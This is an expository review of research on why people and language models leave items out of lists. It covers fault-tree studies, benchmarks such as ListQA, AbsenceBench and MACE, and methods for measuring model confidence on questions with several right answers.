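These answers are in effect estimates of how complete the list is. The second group's answers imply that the battery, fuel and engine branches cover roughly 85% of failures, compared with 53% for the students with the full tree. Both figures weight causes by how often they occur, so they are closer to one minus the missing mass than to the share of possible causes on the list.

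The 53% is an estimate by students, not a figure from repair records. Seeing six causes spelled out may have led the first group to give those causes too much weight. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on what they are shown, but it doesn't establish how large the "other" category should have been.

The instructions also warned the students that the categories on the chart "probably don't cover all possibilities". Because every group received this warning, the experiment cannot show whether it helped, but it plainly was not enough.

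A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a tree with missing branches gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall than people who saw the full tree. By the same logic, an incomplete list of a drug's side effects might hide particular risks and also make the drug seem safer.

Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still did not raise their estimates for "other" enough.

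### Why people give too little to "other"

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When a branch is missing, nothing reminds people of the faults on it, so they underrate those faults. The same paper quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses they should worry about.

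Hirt and Castellan proposed a different explanation in 1988. The boundaries between the branches of a fault tree are unclear, so people may move causes from a missing branch to one that remains. Someone who thinks of a worn spark plug but sees no ignition branch might reasonably count it under "other engine problems". The low figure for "other" would then reflect how people sort the causes, not a failure to remember them.

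A third possibility is that people trust whoever drew the tree. If they assume that a competent engineer would have included every major cause, it makes sense to keep "other" small. This is close to Grice's reasoning about a cooperative speaker, and the students would then have made a sensible inference from a misleading diagram.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations for the shortfall in "other". To measure the effect of trust, they varied the credibility of the tree's cover story. Separately, they had people come up with causes of the fault, to isolate availability, and sort causes into categories, to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem wherever the causes or categories were unclear. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree contains, but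 credibility explained none of the shortfall.

A warning that a list may be incomplete should correct readers who overlook omissions because they trust the author. But if the missing items do not come to mind, readers can accept the warning and still underestimate how much is missing. Russo and Kolzow's results support this second explanation, as does the students' inadequate response to the warning in their instructions. A more specific cue, such as a total or the name of a missing category, would probably work better because it gives readers something to think about.

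Ambiguity is less of a problem for some lists than for others. If a list of Brazil's neighbours omits Guyana, a reader cannot treat it as part of Peru. But the causes of a war, like the categories in a fault tree, have no clear boundaries, so a reader may think a listed cause covers a missing one.

### Lists that people make themselves

The students in the fault-tree experiment judged lists that somebody else had written. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Charles Gettys and Thomas Mehle, with several colleagues, studied people who generated their own lists of hypotheses, for example about what was wrong with a car, and also judged how likely their list was to contain the true explanation. The participants tended to leave out important possibilities and to overestimate how complete their lists were. Mehle and colleagues explained this by availability too, since someone who has just run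 out of ideas struggles to think of other possibilities.

A person estimating how complete their own list is offers the closest human counterpart to a model doing the same. The person has the same gaps in memory when making the estimate as when making the list.

People are overconfident about single answers as well. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. In a second experiment, participants first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration. They still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for about a third of the items, and only 83% of those answers were correct.

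### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) examines how scientists judge a language model's answers about research papers. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, is a fairly small open model that is now well out of date, and it answered from passages that a search program had picked out of the papers. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, and the study is more useful as evidence about how people read such answers.

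The researchers first examined 68 answers to questions that two scientists had written about their own papers. They used these answers to define 20 kinds of error in seven groups, separating incorrect answers from incomplete ones, much as precision differs from recall. For example, one question was about how a team had tested its microphones before using them. The model correctly listed all four types of measurement but left out details such as the calibration frequency and the equipment. The experts considered the answer misleading because the meaning of the measurements depended on those details.

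Ten other scientists then each asked twelve questions about three of their own papers. They commented freely on the answers before going through a checklist of 34 questions based on the classification. All ten noticed at least one kind of incompleteness without the checklist, and eight pointed out that an answer had missed the main point of a paper. Some omissions were harder to see. Only one scientist remarked without prompting that the model had ignored an entire paper, and two did with the checklist. Two mentioned missing references without prompting, and three did with the checklist.

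Incomplete answers were especially common for questions about how a study was carried out, where they made up 44% of all errors. The answer to such a question is often a list of steps. (There were only nine of these questions, so the percentage is rough.)

These readers had written the papers and knew what the answers should contain. One scientist worried that people who had not read the source closely would not notice when the model skipped an important section or paper. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not test this on other readers, but the fault-tree results make the worry plausible, since even mechanics did not notice when entire groups of faults were missing.

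A checklist can remind readers to look up a citation, which only one of the ten scientists had set out to do unprompted. But readers can't answer a checklist question about whether a section is missing if they don't know that the section exists.

The study also offers some evidence on how people react to statements that information is missing. The researchers had instructed the model to include such statements in its answers, and most of the scientists preferred them to unreliable answers. One praised the model for not estimating numbers from figures it could not read. Others were frustrated by the statements when they expected a definite answer. These comments come from interviews, and the researchers did not compare people who saw such a statement with people who did not. The statements also concerned information that the model could not read or find, not the share of a list that might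 be missing.

Some of the admissions were false. In one answer, the model wrote that a paper did not give specific numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8. The scientist who wrote the paper caught the mistake, but a reader without the paper would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

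## Experiments in which the full answer set is known by construction

To spot omissions in a model's list, researchers need to know what the list should contain, and ready-made answer keys often have gaps. For example, WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, gives only "archetype", "original" and "pilot" for "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", so a model that answers "prototype" would be marked wrong.

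In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models list the synonyms recorded in WordNet. As model size increased from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), recall rose from 23% to 58%, but precision fell from 15% to 13%. The larger models may have named more wrong words or more good synonyms that WordNet lacks, and we can't tell which by checking their answers against WordNet's list.

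Answer keys written by experts can be just as unreliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations. Other researchers use these notes as answer keys. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

Researchers can guarantee a complete answer key by inventing the facts or by choosing a rule that a computer can check. But the resulting questions look less like the ones people ask.

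### Invented diaries

Prato and colleagues invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight numbered diary entries. Each entry had one to eight random details, such as the time of day. The training data contained every entry. For 90% of the diarists, it also contained a request to recall all of that person's entries in order, and the correct response. The researchers tested the models on the other 10%. A response counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes in any of them.

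With 32,000 diarists, a 125-million-parameter OPT model got 92% right, while the smallest Flan-T5 got 13%. A model that reproduced every entry perfectly but guessed the number of entries would get one in eight right, or 12.5%. Flan-T5's score therefore fits the researchers' conclusion that the models had difficulty with the number of entries, not their content.

Larger models generally did better, but only with enough data. The 125-million-parameter OPT kept improving up to 64,000 diarists, whereas one with 7 million parameters peaked at 4,000. Earlier training made the task harder to learn for the smallest Pythia model, which got 22% right starting from its published weights and 46% starting from random ones.

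Every model also did much better when Prato and colleagues merged each person's entries into one training document, and all the Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect. The models could evidently store and reproduce a full set of entries, but had trouble gathering entries spread across documents. Many real sets are scattered in this way, since few pages list every novel with a lighthouse keeper in it. The models did no worse on people with eight entries than on people with one.

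The researchers also wrote the start of the response and had OPT and Pythia models continue it. When the response began with the first and third entries, the models continued with the fourth and fifth and did not return to the second. When it began with the last entry followed by the first, they continued with the second and third but eventually skipped some entries. The models seem to have learned to follow the numbering and stop at the right place, without checking which entries were already on the list.

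Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about a topic. This is knowledge in a narrow sense, because a model shows it only by stopping at the right point. Prato and colleagues did not ask the models how many entries there were or how sure they were that none was missing. The models were also small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, are now old, and had been trained on this exact task with thousands of other diarists. Prato and colleagues note that the repeated training made the models overfit to the task. They suggest that a better test would include the diaries in the initial training of a much larger model, but they lacked the computing power to run it.

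### Judging words and listing them

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues needs no memory. A model sees 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends with the letter s". In the listing task, it must list every word that fits the rule. In the judging task, it sees one word at a time and answers yes or no to whether the word fits. A program computes the right answers for all 240 sets of words.

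The table gives F1 scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, without a reasoning step. For the last column, the model wrote the rule as a short program, which the researchers ran on the same words. They did not try this with the largest model.

| Parameters | Listing | Judging | Gap | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
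| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 | not tested |

Larger models were better at both listing and judging, but the gap between the two did not close. Judging was also far from perfect, probably because models process text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. A second version avoids that difficulty by using numbers, with rules such as "is even" or "is prime". The largest model then judged every number correctly, but its lists had an F1 of only 0.79.

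Chen and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the probability of a list into two parts, which correspond to deciding what to write next and deciding when to stop:

P(list) = P(item 1) × P(item 2 | item 1) × … × P(stop | all items so far)

The vertical bar means "given". Each item depends on the ones before it, and the model writes it before considering the remaining candidates. Judging a single word involves neither decision.

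Small flaws in either part add up over a long list. If a model never names a wrong item but has a 5% chance of stopping after each one, its chance of finishing a ten-item list is 0.95^9, or about 63%.

Variations of the experiment help to separate the two parts. In one, the model filled in a form with "true" or "false" for each of the 15 words, so it no longer had to decide when to stop. This raised the F1 of the 14-billion-parameter model from 0.40 to 0.53, still far below its 0.76 for judging. (The 0.40 is lower than the figure in the table partly because the researchers limited the length of the output differently.) In a similar test, the largest model scored 0.48 when it wrote a plain list, 0.71 when it labelled all the words in one reply, and 0.72 when it judged them separately. So at that size, nearly the whole gap came from having to write a list instead of labelling each word.

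The length of the lists is also evidence against early stopping as the main cause. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model listed 5.5 words on average, while the correct lists averaged 4.9. Its F1 was 0.42, which implies that only about two words on a typical list were right. It therefore made about as many fabrications as omissions, although Chen and colleagues call omission the dominant error. A version of the model without assistant training listed 8.5 words and was no more accurate, so it is unlikely that assistant training caused the problem by teaching the model to be brief.

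Many of the missing words appeared when the model tried again. The largest model's recall was 0.54 for one list and 0.84 for the combined words of 16 lists. It reached roughly 0.98 by judging each word, so even the combined lists left out words that it would have recognised.

### When there is a rule to apply

The last column of the table shows that the smallest model, which was very poor at listing the words, could write a program that picked them out almost perfectly. Its bad lists therefore did not come from misunderstanding the question.

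The prompt stated the rule, however, so the model only had to restate it in code. Chen and colleagues did not test whether models can work out a rule from examples. Some real questions have a usable rule. For example, a model that knows Brazil borders every South American country except Chile and Ecuador could apply that rule to a list of the continent's countries. But no short program can pick out the novels with a lighthouse keeper from a list of titles.

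A reasoning step had much the same effect as writing the rule. Chen and colleagues gave the word task to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, two much stronger models that newer ones have since replaced. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging. With a small amount of reasoning, its listing score rose to 0.98 and the gap between the two scores shrank to 0.008, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap for Opus 4.8 fell from 0.08 to 0.035. The gaps probably shrank because reasoning lets a model go through the words one by one before it writes its list. The Qwen models' poor results therefore show how they perform when answering quickly, not a fixed limit on what language models can do.

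Reasoning helped less reliably with software tests. Models wrote tests meant to accept every correct program for a task and reject all others. The Qwen models' tests accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, mostly because they checked for the wrong output or enforced unstated requirements. With reasoning, Opus 4.8 wrote much better tests, but GPT-5.1 did not. The set of accepted programs is again too small, but the fault is different from leaving items off a list.

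### Planted errors

A model that leaves out an item might still notice the gap when it checks the list. To test this, Chen and colleagues showed models lists of synonyms based on WordNet and asked which words to remove and which to add. Some lists matched WordNet exactly, some had two wrong words added, and some were missing two correct words.

| Parameters | Wrong words found | Missing words found | Words added per correct list |
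|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models found wrong words six or seven times as often as missing ones. The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also added more than five words to lists that already matched WordNet. Some of these may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

GPT-5.1 did the same with the 15-word lists, where it could see all the candidates and the answer key had no gaps. It found 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Chen and colleagues subtract these false alarms from the detection rates, which leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance. The subtraction probably understates how well the model detects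 omissions, because a word added at random would usually not be one of the two that the researchers had removed. The raw rates overstate detection, so the true difference is likely to lie between the raw and adjusted figures.

The imbalance arises because a reviewer, human or model, can see a wrong word on the page but has to think of a missing word before checking it. A review that only removes items can therefore raise precision but not recall.

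Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system they ran that had produced 43,227 school test questions, although the full answer sets were not known by construction. For fill-in-the-blank questions, a model had to write a key listing every acceptable answer, and a further step reviewed the key. Over successive rounds of review, wrong answers in the keys became rarer while omissions became more common. A commercial grading program attributed 316 errors in the keys to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. But when the program regraded fill-in questions it had failed, it failed only 25% of them again, so Chen and colleagues treat the ratio of nearly ten to one as a sign that omissions outnumber wrong answers, but not of by how much.

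Fox and colleagues planted errors in longer texts. They built 500 pairs of medical notes in which the two notes differed by a single fact, and had models score each note against the transcript of the consultation. Because real notes repeat facts, removing every trace of one was difficult, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the researchers' checks.

The experiment compared eight ways of instructing the model that scored the notes. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, it got the lower score in 79–94% of pairs. When the flawed note was missing a fact, it got the lower score in only 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

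People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. In the fault-tree experiments, by contrast, even mechanics overlooked missing branches. The doctors may have done better because they have a definite idea of what a note should contain.

### Lines removed from a document

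*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, then asked for exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences, and proposed changes to software. These tasks should be easier than judging a medical note, because the model can read the missing lines in the original.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems, but only 31% on software changes, where no model exceeded 40%. Reasoning helped modestly, but it used an average of 8,000 extra tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), more than the two versions of the document contained together. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been copying out the document to find the gaps.

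Three of the models did far better at finding lines that the researchers had inserted, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on software changes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or in code even without the original to compare against.

Fu and colleagues propose that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier parts of a text, because a gap contains nothing for attention to pick out. In support, they found that scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they put a marker in place of each missing line. But the marker also shows where the gaps are and how many there are, so the result does not establish that attention is the cause. In practice, nobody can mark the gaps in a list without already knowing where they are.

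The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because a model can copy a long missing passage in one go, while scattered single lines interrupt it each time. If the same holds for other lists, nearly complete ones may be the hardest to check.

In June 2026, models from 2025 still held the top four places on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models, using legal contracts, software changes and school maths problems. GPT-5.2 scored highest in most conditions, ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Reasoning consistently improved GPT-5.2's results on contracts, so without it the model had been overlooking some of the missing lines or naming wrong ones. Reasoning did not reliably help Gemini 3.0 Flash.

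Tong and colleagues also put stray spaces inside words, as happens in scanned documents. A moderate number of spaces hurt the models' performance more than a space between every pair of letters. Three worked examples in the prompt did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash, the only model they tried this with. Noticing a missing line may therefore depend on matching the exact text, which a model cannot do when it checks a list against its own memory.

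### Puzzles with many possible cases

Each word list had one simple rule, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to harder rules. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on Chinese logic puzzles with many interacting rules. The main set has 195 puzzles and 922 questions, some of which ask for every case that the rules allow. Two AI agents separately translated each puzzle into a formal model, and a solver program computed the answers. A human expert oversaw the checks, and the researchers kept a puzzle only if both corrected translations gave the same answers.

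All seven models used their highest reasoning setting, yet listing too few or too many cases made up 50–64% of each model's errors. Six of the seven left out valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 23% of errors were omissions and 27% were additions. Misread rules or conditions accounted for 12–26% of errors. A language model sorted the errors into these categories, so the boundaries between them are approximate.

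These figures are shares of errors, not error rates. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the questions correctly, so listing errors affected fewer than 4% of its answers. The two best models made errors less often on questions with larger answer sets or counts than on those with smaller ones. The error rate on the larger ones was half as high for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7 times as high for Claude Opus 5. For GLM-5.3, it was 2.3 times as high.

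A harder set of 100 puzzles has too many combinations to work through in text. No model got more than 16% right without tools. Every model improved when it could write and run code, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 16% to 56%. The models' programs commonly generated all candidate solutions and kept those that satisfied the rules, much like the small programs in the word experiment. The remaining failures show the limit of this approach. If a model mistranslates a rule into code, its program will produce a precise but wrong list.

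### Which causes of omission the experiments isolate

The table shows which of the three causes of omission (missing knowledge, failed recall and early stopping) each design leaves open.

| Design | Never learned | Not recalled | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries | Unlikely, as the models memorised the entries | Possible | Possible, and the main difficulty for small models |
| 15-word lists | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible, except when the model labels every word |
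| Synonyms | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Lines removed from a document | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Logic puzzles | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

The diaries come closest to isolating the decision to stop. Their entries are numbered, so a model that has just written the fourth can easily tell what comes next, but it may not know whether there is a fifth. The models had more trouble choosing the next word in the word lists, which have no such order, and they often wrote too many words instead of too few.

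When the prompt contains all the necessary information, as in the word lists, edited documents and puzzles, the model can also miss an item for reasons unrelated to memory. It may not have compared two lines, tested a word against the rule, or worked out that a case was possible. Reasoning and code help with these omissions because they let the model check the candidates one by one.

None of the designs isolates failed recall, though the diary experiment comes closest by using merged documents to show that scattered entries are harder to gather. A model that gives too few entries may have failed to recall the next one or may have wrongly concluded that there was none. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the same model about each missing entry individually, as Calderon and colleagues did with single facts.

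## Factual list questions and the confidence scores models give them

Invented diaries and word puzzles have perfect answer keys, but people mostly ask models about the real world, where somebody has to compile the key by hand. Two early sets of real-world list questions, QAMPARI and QUEST, appeared in 2023. For the more recent ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had 44 annotators write questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables, and a second annotator checked each question. Most questions specify a period, such as 2000 to 2024, so that the right answer does not change later. Answers were allowed up to ten items, but they average 4.7 and none has more than eight.

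### How ListQA scores a list

A model may write "NE Patriots" where the answer key has "New England Patriots", or give the right items in a different order. ListQA's scoring program therefore splits both lists into items and counts the words each pair has in common. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the most overlap. A second language model marks each pair as correct or incorrect, and any unpaired item counts as wrong.

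Four films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. One model named three of them but left out *Kanarie* and added *Wonderlus*, which was only nominated, so its precision and recall were both 3/4. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran score items separately because a model that judges a whole list at once tends to accept it if most items look plausible. Human graders who checked 3,313 items agreed with the scoring model on 93% of them.

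About 40% of the questions also ask for details of each item, and an item counts as correct only if those details are correct. One asks for large sports venues that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, with their city, capacity and home teams. Claude Opus 4.6 named three of the five venues, but its entry for one of them was missing a home team. Two of its three items were therefore correct, which gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.50.

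### What models list from memory

Without a reasoning step, GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1, at 36.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 35.0%. The best result with reasoning was 60.7%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table gives recall and precision separately for some of the 34 models. Both come from a simple text search, which counts each requested detail separately and ignores the layout of the answer. The search is more lenient than the F1 score in those respects, but it misses correct answers that are worded differently, so the F1 column cannot be calculated from the other two.

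| Model | Reasoning | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 59.6% | 63.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 59.7% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 43.0% | 52.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 37.8% | 43.7% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 43.2% | 50.8% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 40.2% | 45.6% | 34.6% |
| Nova Premier | No | 39.5% | 41.6% | 31.6% |
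| DeepSeek V3.1 | No | 36.0% | 40.8% | 29.3% |

Human graders also scored three models on about 200 questions. GPT-5.4 listed 37% of the right answers (recall), and 35% of the answers it listed were right (precision). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38% on both measures.

Their lists were not short, however. GPT-5.4 gave 5.4 items per question and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 5.0, slightly more than the average number of right answers in ListQA. Qwen 3.5 122B gave 7.0 items, but its recall was only 19%. A reader could not have guessed from the length of these lists that most of the right answers were missing. (The prompt told the models that every answer has three to ten items, so the lengths say little about when a model would stop by itself.)

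Scores also vary widely around these averages. About 39% of the lists from Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, some because of their format, and the rest averaged about 57%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the scores cluster at both ends, with many lists nearly right and many almost entirely wrong. A model that stated its average recall for every list would therefore mislead readers about most of them.

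Questions with three right answers were only slightly easier than those with more, usually by one to three points of F1. But a model with a 60% chance of naming each item, independently of the others, would complete 22% of three-item lists and under 2% of eight-item lists.

Models did worse on questions limited to a time period than on those about fixed historical facts, and worse on questions about Africa and Asia than on those about the Americas and Europe. Because 78% of the questions concern the United States, the overall scores probably overstate how well the models handle lists about other parts of the world. Language may explain part of the regional gap, since all the questions are in English and many local facts appear mainly in other languages.

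### What reasoning and a source page change

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested eight models with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised the F1 of all eight. The gains ranged from 2.7 points for Gemma 4 31B to 9.2 for GPT-5.4 mini. Precision rose more than recall for both Claude Opus 4.6 (5.2 points compared with 3.0) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (8.6 compared with 5.2), so reasoning seems to have helped these models avoid wrong items more than find missing ones.

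Reasoning helped much more with the word lists of Chen and colleagues, but the prompt for that task contained all the candidates. A model that lists award winners from memory has to recall them first.

More reasoning did not necessarily mean better lists either. Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning setting beat Gemini 3 Flash on a high one, which suggests that the amount a model knows matters more. (Neither can run without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of their lead over the other models comes from it.)

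Giving the models the Wikipedia page made a far larger difference. Gemma 4 31B rose from 16.0% to 80.5% and overtook GPT-5.4 mini, which rose from 27.0% to 75.8%. Most omissions on ListQA therefore come from facts the models lack or fail to recall, not from difficulty composing a list.

The modest effect of reasoning weakly suggests that many of the missing facts were never learned. If most of them were stored but hard to recall, reasoning should probably have helped more, as it did with the single facts Calderon and colleagues tested. But Claude Opus 4.6 was limited to 2,048 reasoning tokens, and recalling several items may be harder than recalling one.

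Besides the facts, the page contains the table that the annotators used, so it gives the model all the candidates in one place and shows which source's version counts. The gain would probably be smaller if the same facts were scattered across dozens of documents. Prato and colleagues found a similar effect in training, where models recalled diary entries much better when one document contained them all.

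### Four measures of confidence

ListQA does not prompt models to state their confidence, and models get no credit for saying that a list may be incomplete. Research on confidence has mostly used questions that need only one answer, and relies on four kinds of measure.

The first is **token probability**. A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. At 0.99 per token, an answer of 286 tokens has a probability of 6%. Researchers often correct for length, but the score still depends on wording, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer and split the probability between them.

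P(True) avoids this because the model judges a finished answer. Kadavath and colleagues gave the model the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and recorded the probability it assigned to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. They improved with 20 examples.

Showing the model several of its own attempts also helped, though less with long answers, such as computer programs, than with short ones. In one example, the question is who the third US president was, and the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. The model then judges whether James Monroe is right.

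Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether models can judge completeness. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". To choose it correctly, a model has to detect that the right answer is missing. Accuracy and calibration both fell markedly, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Giving it 20 examples did not help. These models date from 2022, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a model can be well calibrated when comparing the options it is given and still fail to detect that the right one is absent.

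**Verbal confidence** is a number the model gives, such as "90% sure". The fourth measure, **agreement between samples**, requires asking the model the same question several times. If 18 of 20 answers have the same meaning, the confidence in that answer is 0.90.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 685,000 responses to science and arithmetic questions from up to 20 open models. Only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered around a few high values whether or not the answer was right, although the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. P(True) was often close to 1. Multiplying confidence across the tokens of long answers gave values near zero.

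The failure of P(True) probably has the same cause as a problem with token probabilities. Many instruction-tuned models (text predictors trained further to act as assistants) put nearly all the probability on one option, and P(True) relies on the probabilities of two such options. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models largely avoided the problem, perhaps because they considered several options before choosing.

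Agreement between samples can also be a misleading measure of confidence. If a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, the wrong answer gets a high confidence score, and a question with several valid readings can produce varied answers even if the model understands each reading perfectly. Müller and colleagues found no sign that either problem was common in their data, but they used multiple-choice and arithmetic questions with clear answers, which are easier cases than questions with many right answers.

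### When several answers are right

Suppose someone asks a model 20 times to name a moon of Jupiter that Galileo discovered. There are four: Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. The model names Io six times, Europa five times, Ganymede five times and Callisto three times. Once it says Titan, which orbits Saturn. The model is right 19 times out of 20, but a confidence score based on agreement is only 0.30, because the most frequent answer, Io, makes up just 6 of the 20 answers.

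If the question had only one right answer, a model with the same split would be right at most 30% of the time. Its confidence would again be 0.30, although this model is mostly guessing and the earlier one is nearly always right.

Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions, to measure this effect. The questions cover six fields: awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. Each field has 500 questions with one right answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the wording, so differences in phrasing cannot explain the results.

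Most of the facts come from Wikidata, which has many gaps. The researchers therefore kept only subjects whose records looked complete, such as awards with one winner per year and no missing years. Ten people then checked the remaining entries for errors and missing answers.

Researchers tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on nine 2024 models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. The table shows average accuracy and confidence for Llama 3.1 70B.

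| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Token probability (perplexity) | 77.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Verbal confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Accuracy was higher on questions with more right answers, but confidence was lower on nearly every measure. Confidence measured by agreement was only three points above accuracy when there was one right answer, but 26 points below it when there were six. Verbal confidence hardly changed, but it was far too high throughout. P(True) was also fairly stable. This is because the model judges an answer after giving it, so the other right answers matter less.

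Some of the rise in accuracy may not reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues mention an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 such numbers, so a model that picked at random from that range would be right about three-quarters of the time.

Agreement fell more steeply for larger models. Between questions with one right answer and questions with six, it fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 5.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues think this is because larger models know more of the right answers and switch between them. To test this, they counted the answers to which each model gave a probability above 0.1. Larger models had more of these answers than smaller ones, and the difference grew with the number of right answers.

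That count is the closest the study comes to measuring recall, but it cannot exceed nine, because each counted answer must have a probability above 0.1 and the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The count also includes wrong answers that the model gives a probability above 0.1.

### Semantic Confidence Aggregation

To correct for the split between right answers, Wang and colleagues propose Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), which adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the most frequent one. The method first groups answers with the same meaning into clusters. The confidence of a cluster *C* is the sum of the token probabilities of its answers:

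*P*(*C*) = sum of *p*(*s*) over all answers *s* in *C*

The confidence for the question is the sum of *P*(*C*) over all clusters above a threshold τ, which removes answers that probably came up by chance.

In the example of Jupiter's moons, suppose that the model gives Io a probability of 0.30, Europa 0.25, Ganymede 0.24, Callisto 0.15 and Titan 0.04. If each distinct answer counts once and τ is 0.05, the method drops Titan and the confidence is

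0.30 + 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.94

This is close to the true accuracy of 0.95, while agreement gave 0.30.

But the sum would be just as high if all four names were wrong, since the formula doesn't depend on correctness. The method can work only if a model that doesn't know the answer spreads its guesses over many low-probability answers. Wang and colleagues report that wrong answers tend to have low probabilities. A model that divides most of its probability among four plausible wrong answers would be an exception.

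They judge the methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The results below are again for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Only questions with one right answer | All questions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Confidence Aggregation | 80.6% | 76.7% |
| Agreement between samples | 80.2% | 75.3% |
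| Token probability (perplexity) | 80.9% | 73.8% |
| P(True) | 72.9% | 66.7% |
| Verbal confidence | 58.4% | 55.8% |

SCA was the best method on the mixed questions, but it was only 1.4 points ahead of agreement, and its own score still fell by about four points. Setting the threshold τ to zero gave the same result on the mixed questions, so a developer can add the probabilities without grouping the answers. SCA needs access to token probabilities, while agreement needs only the text.

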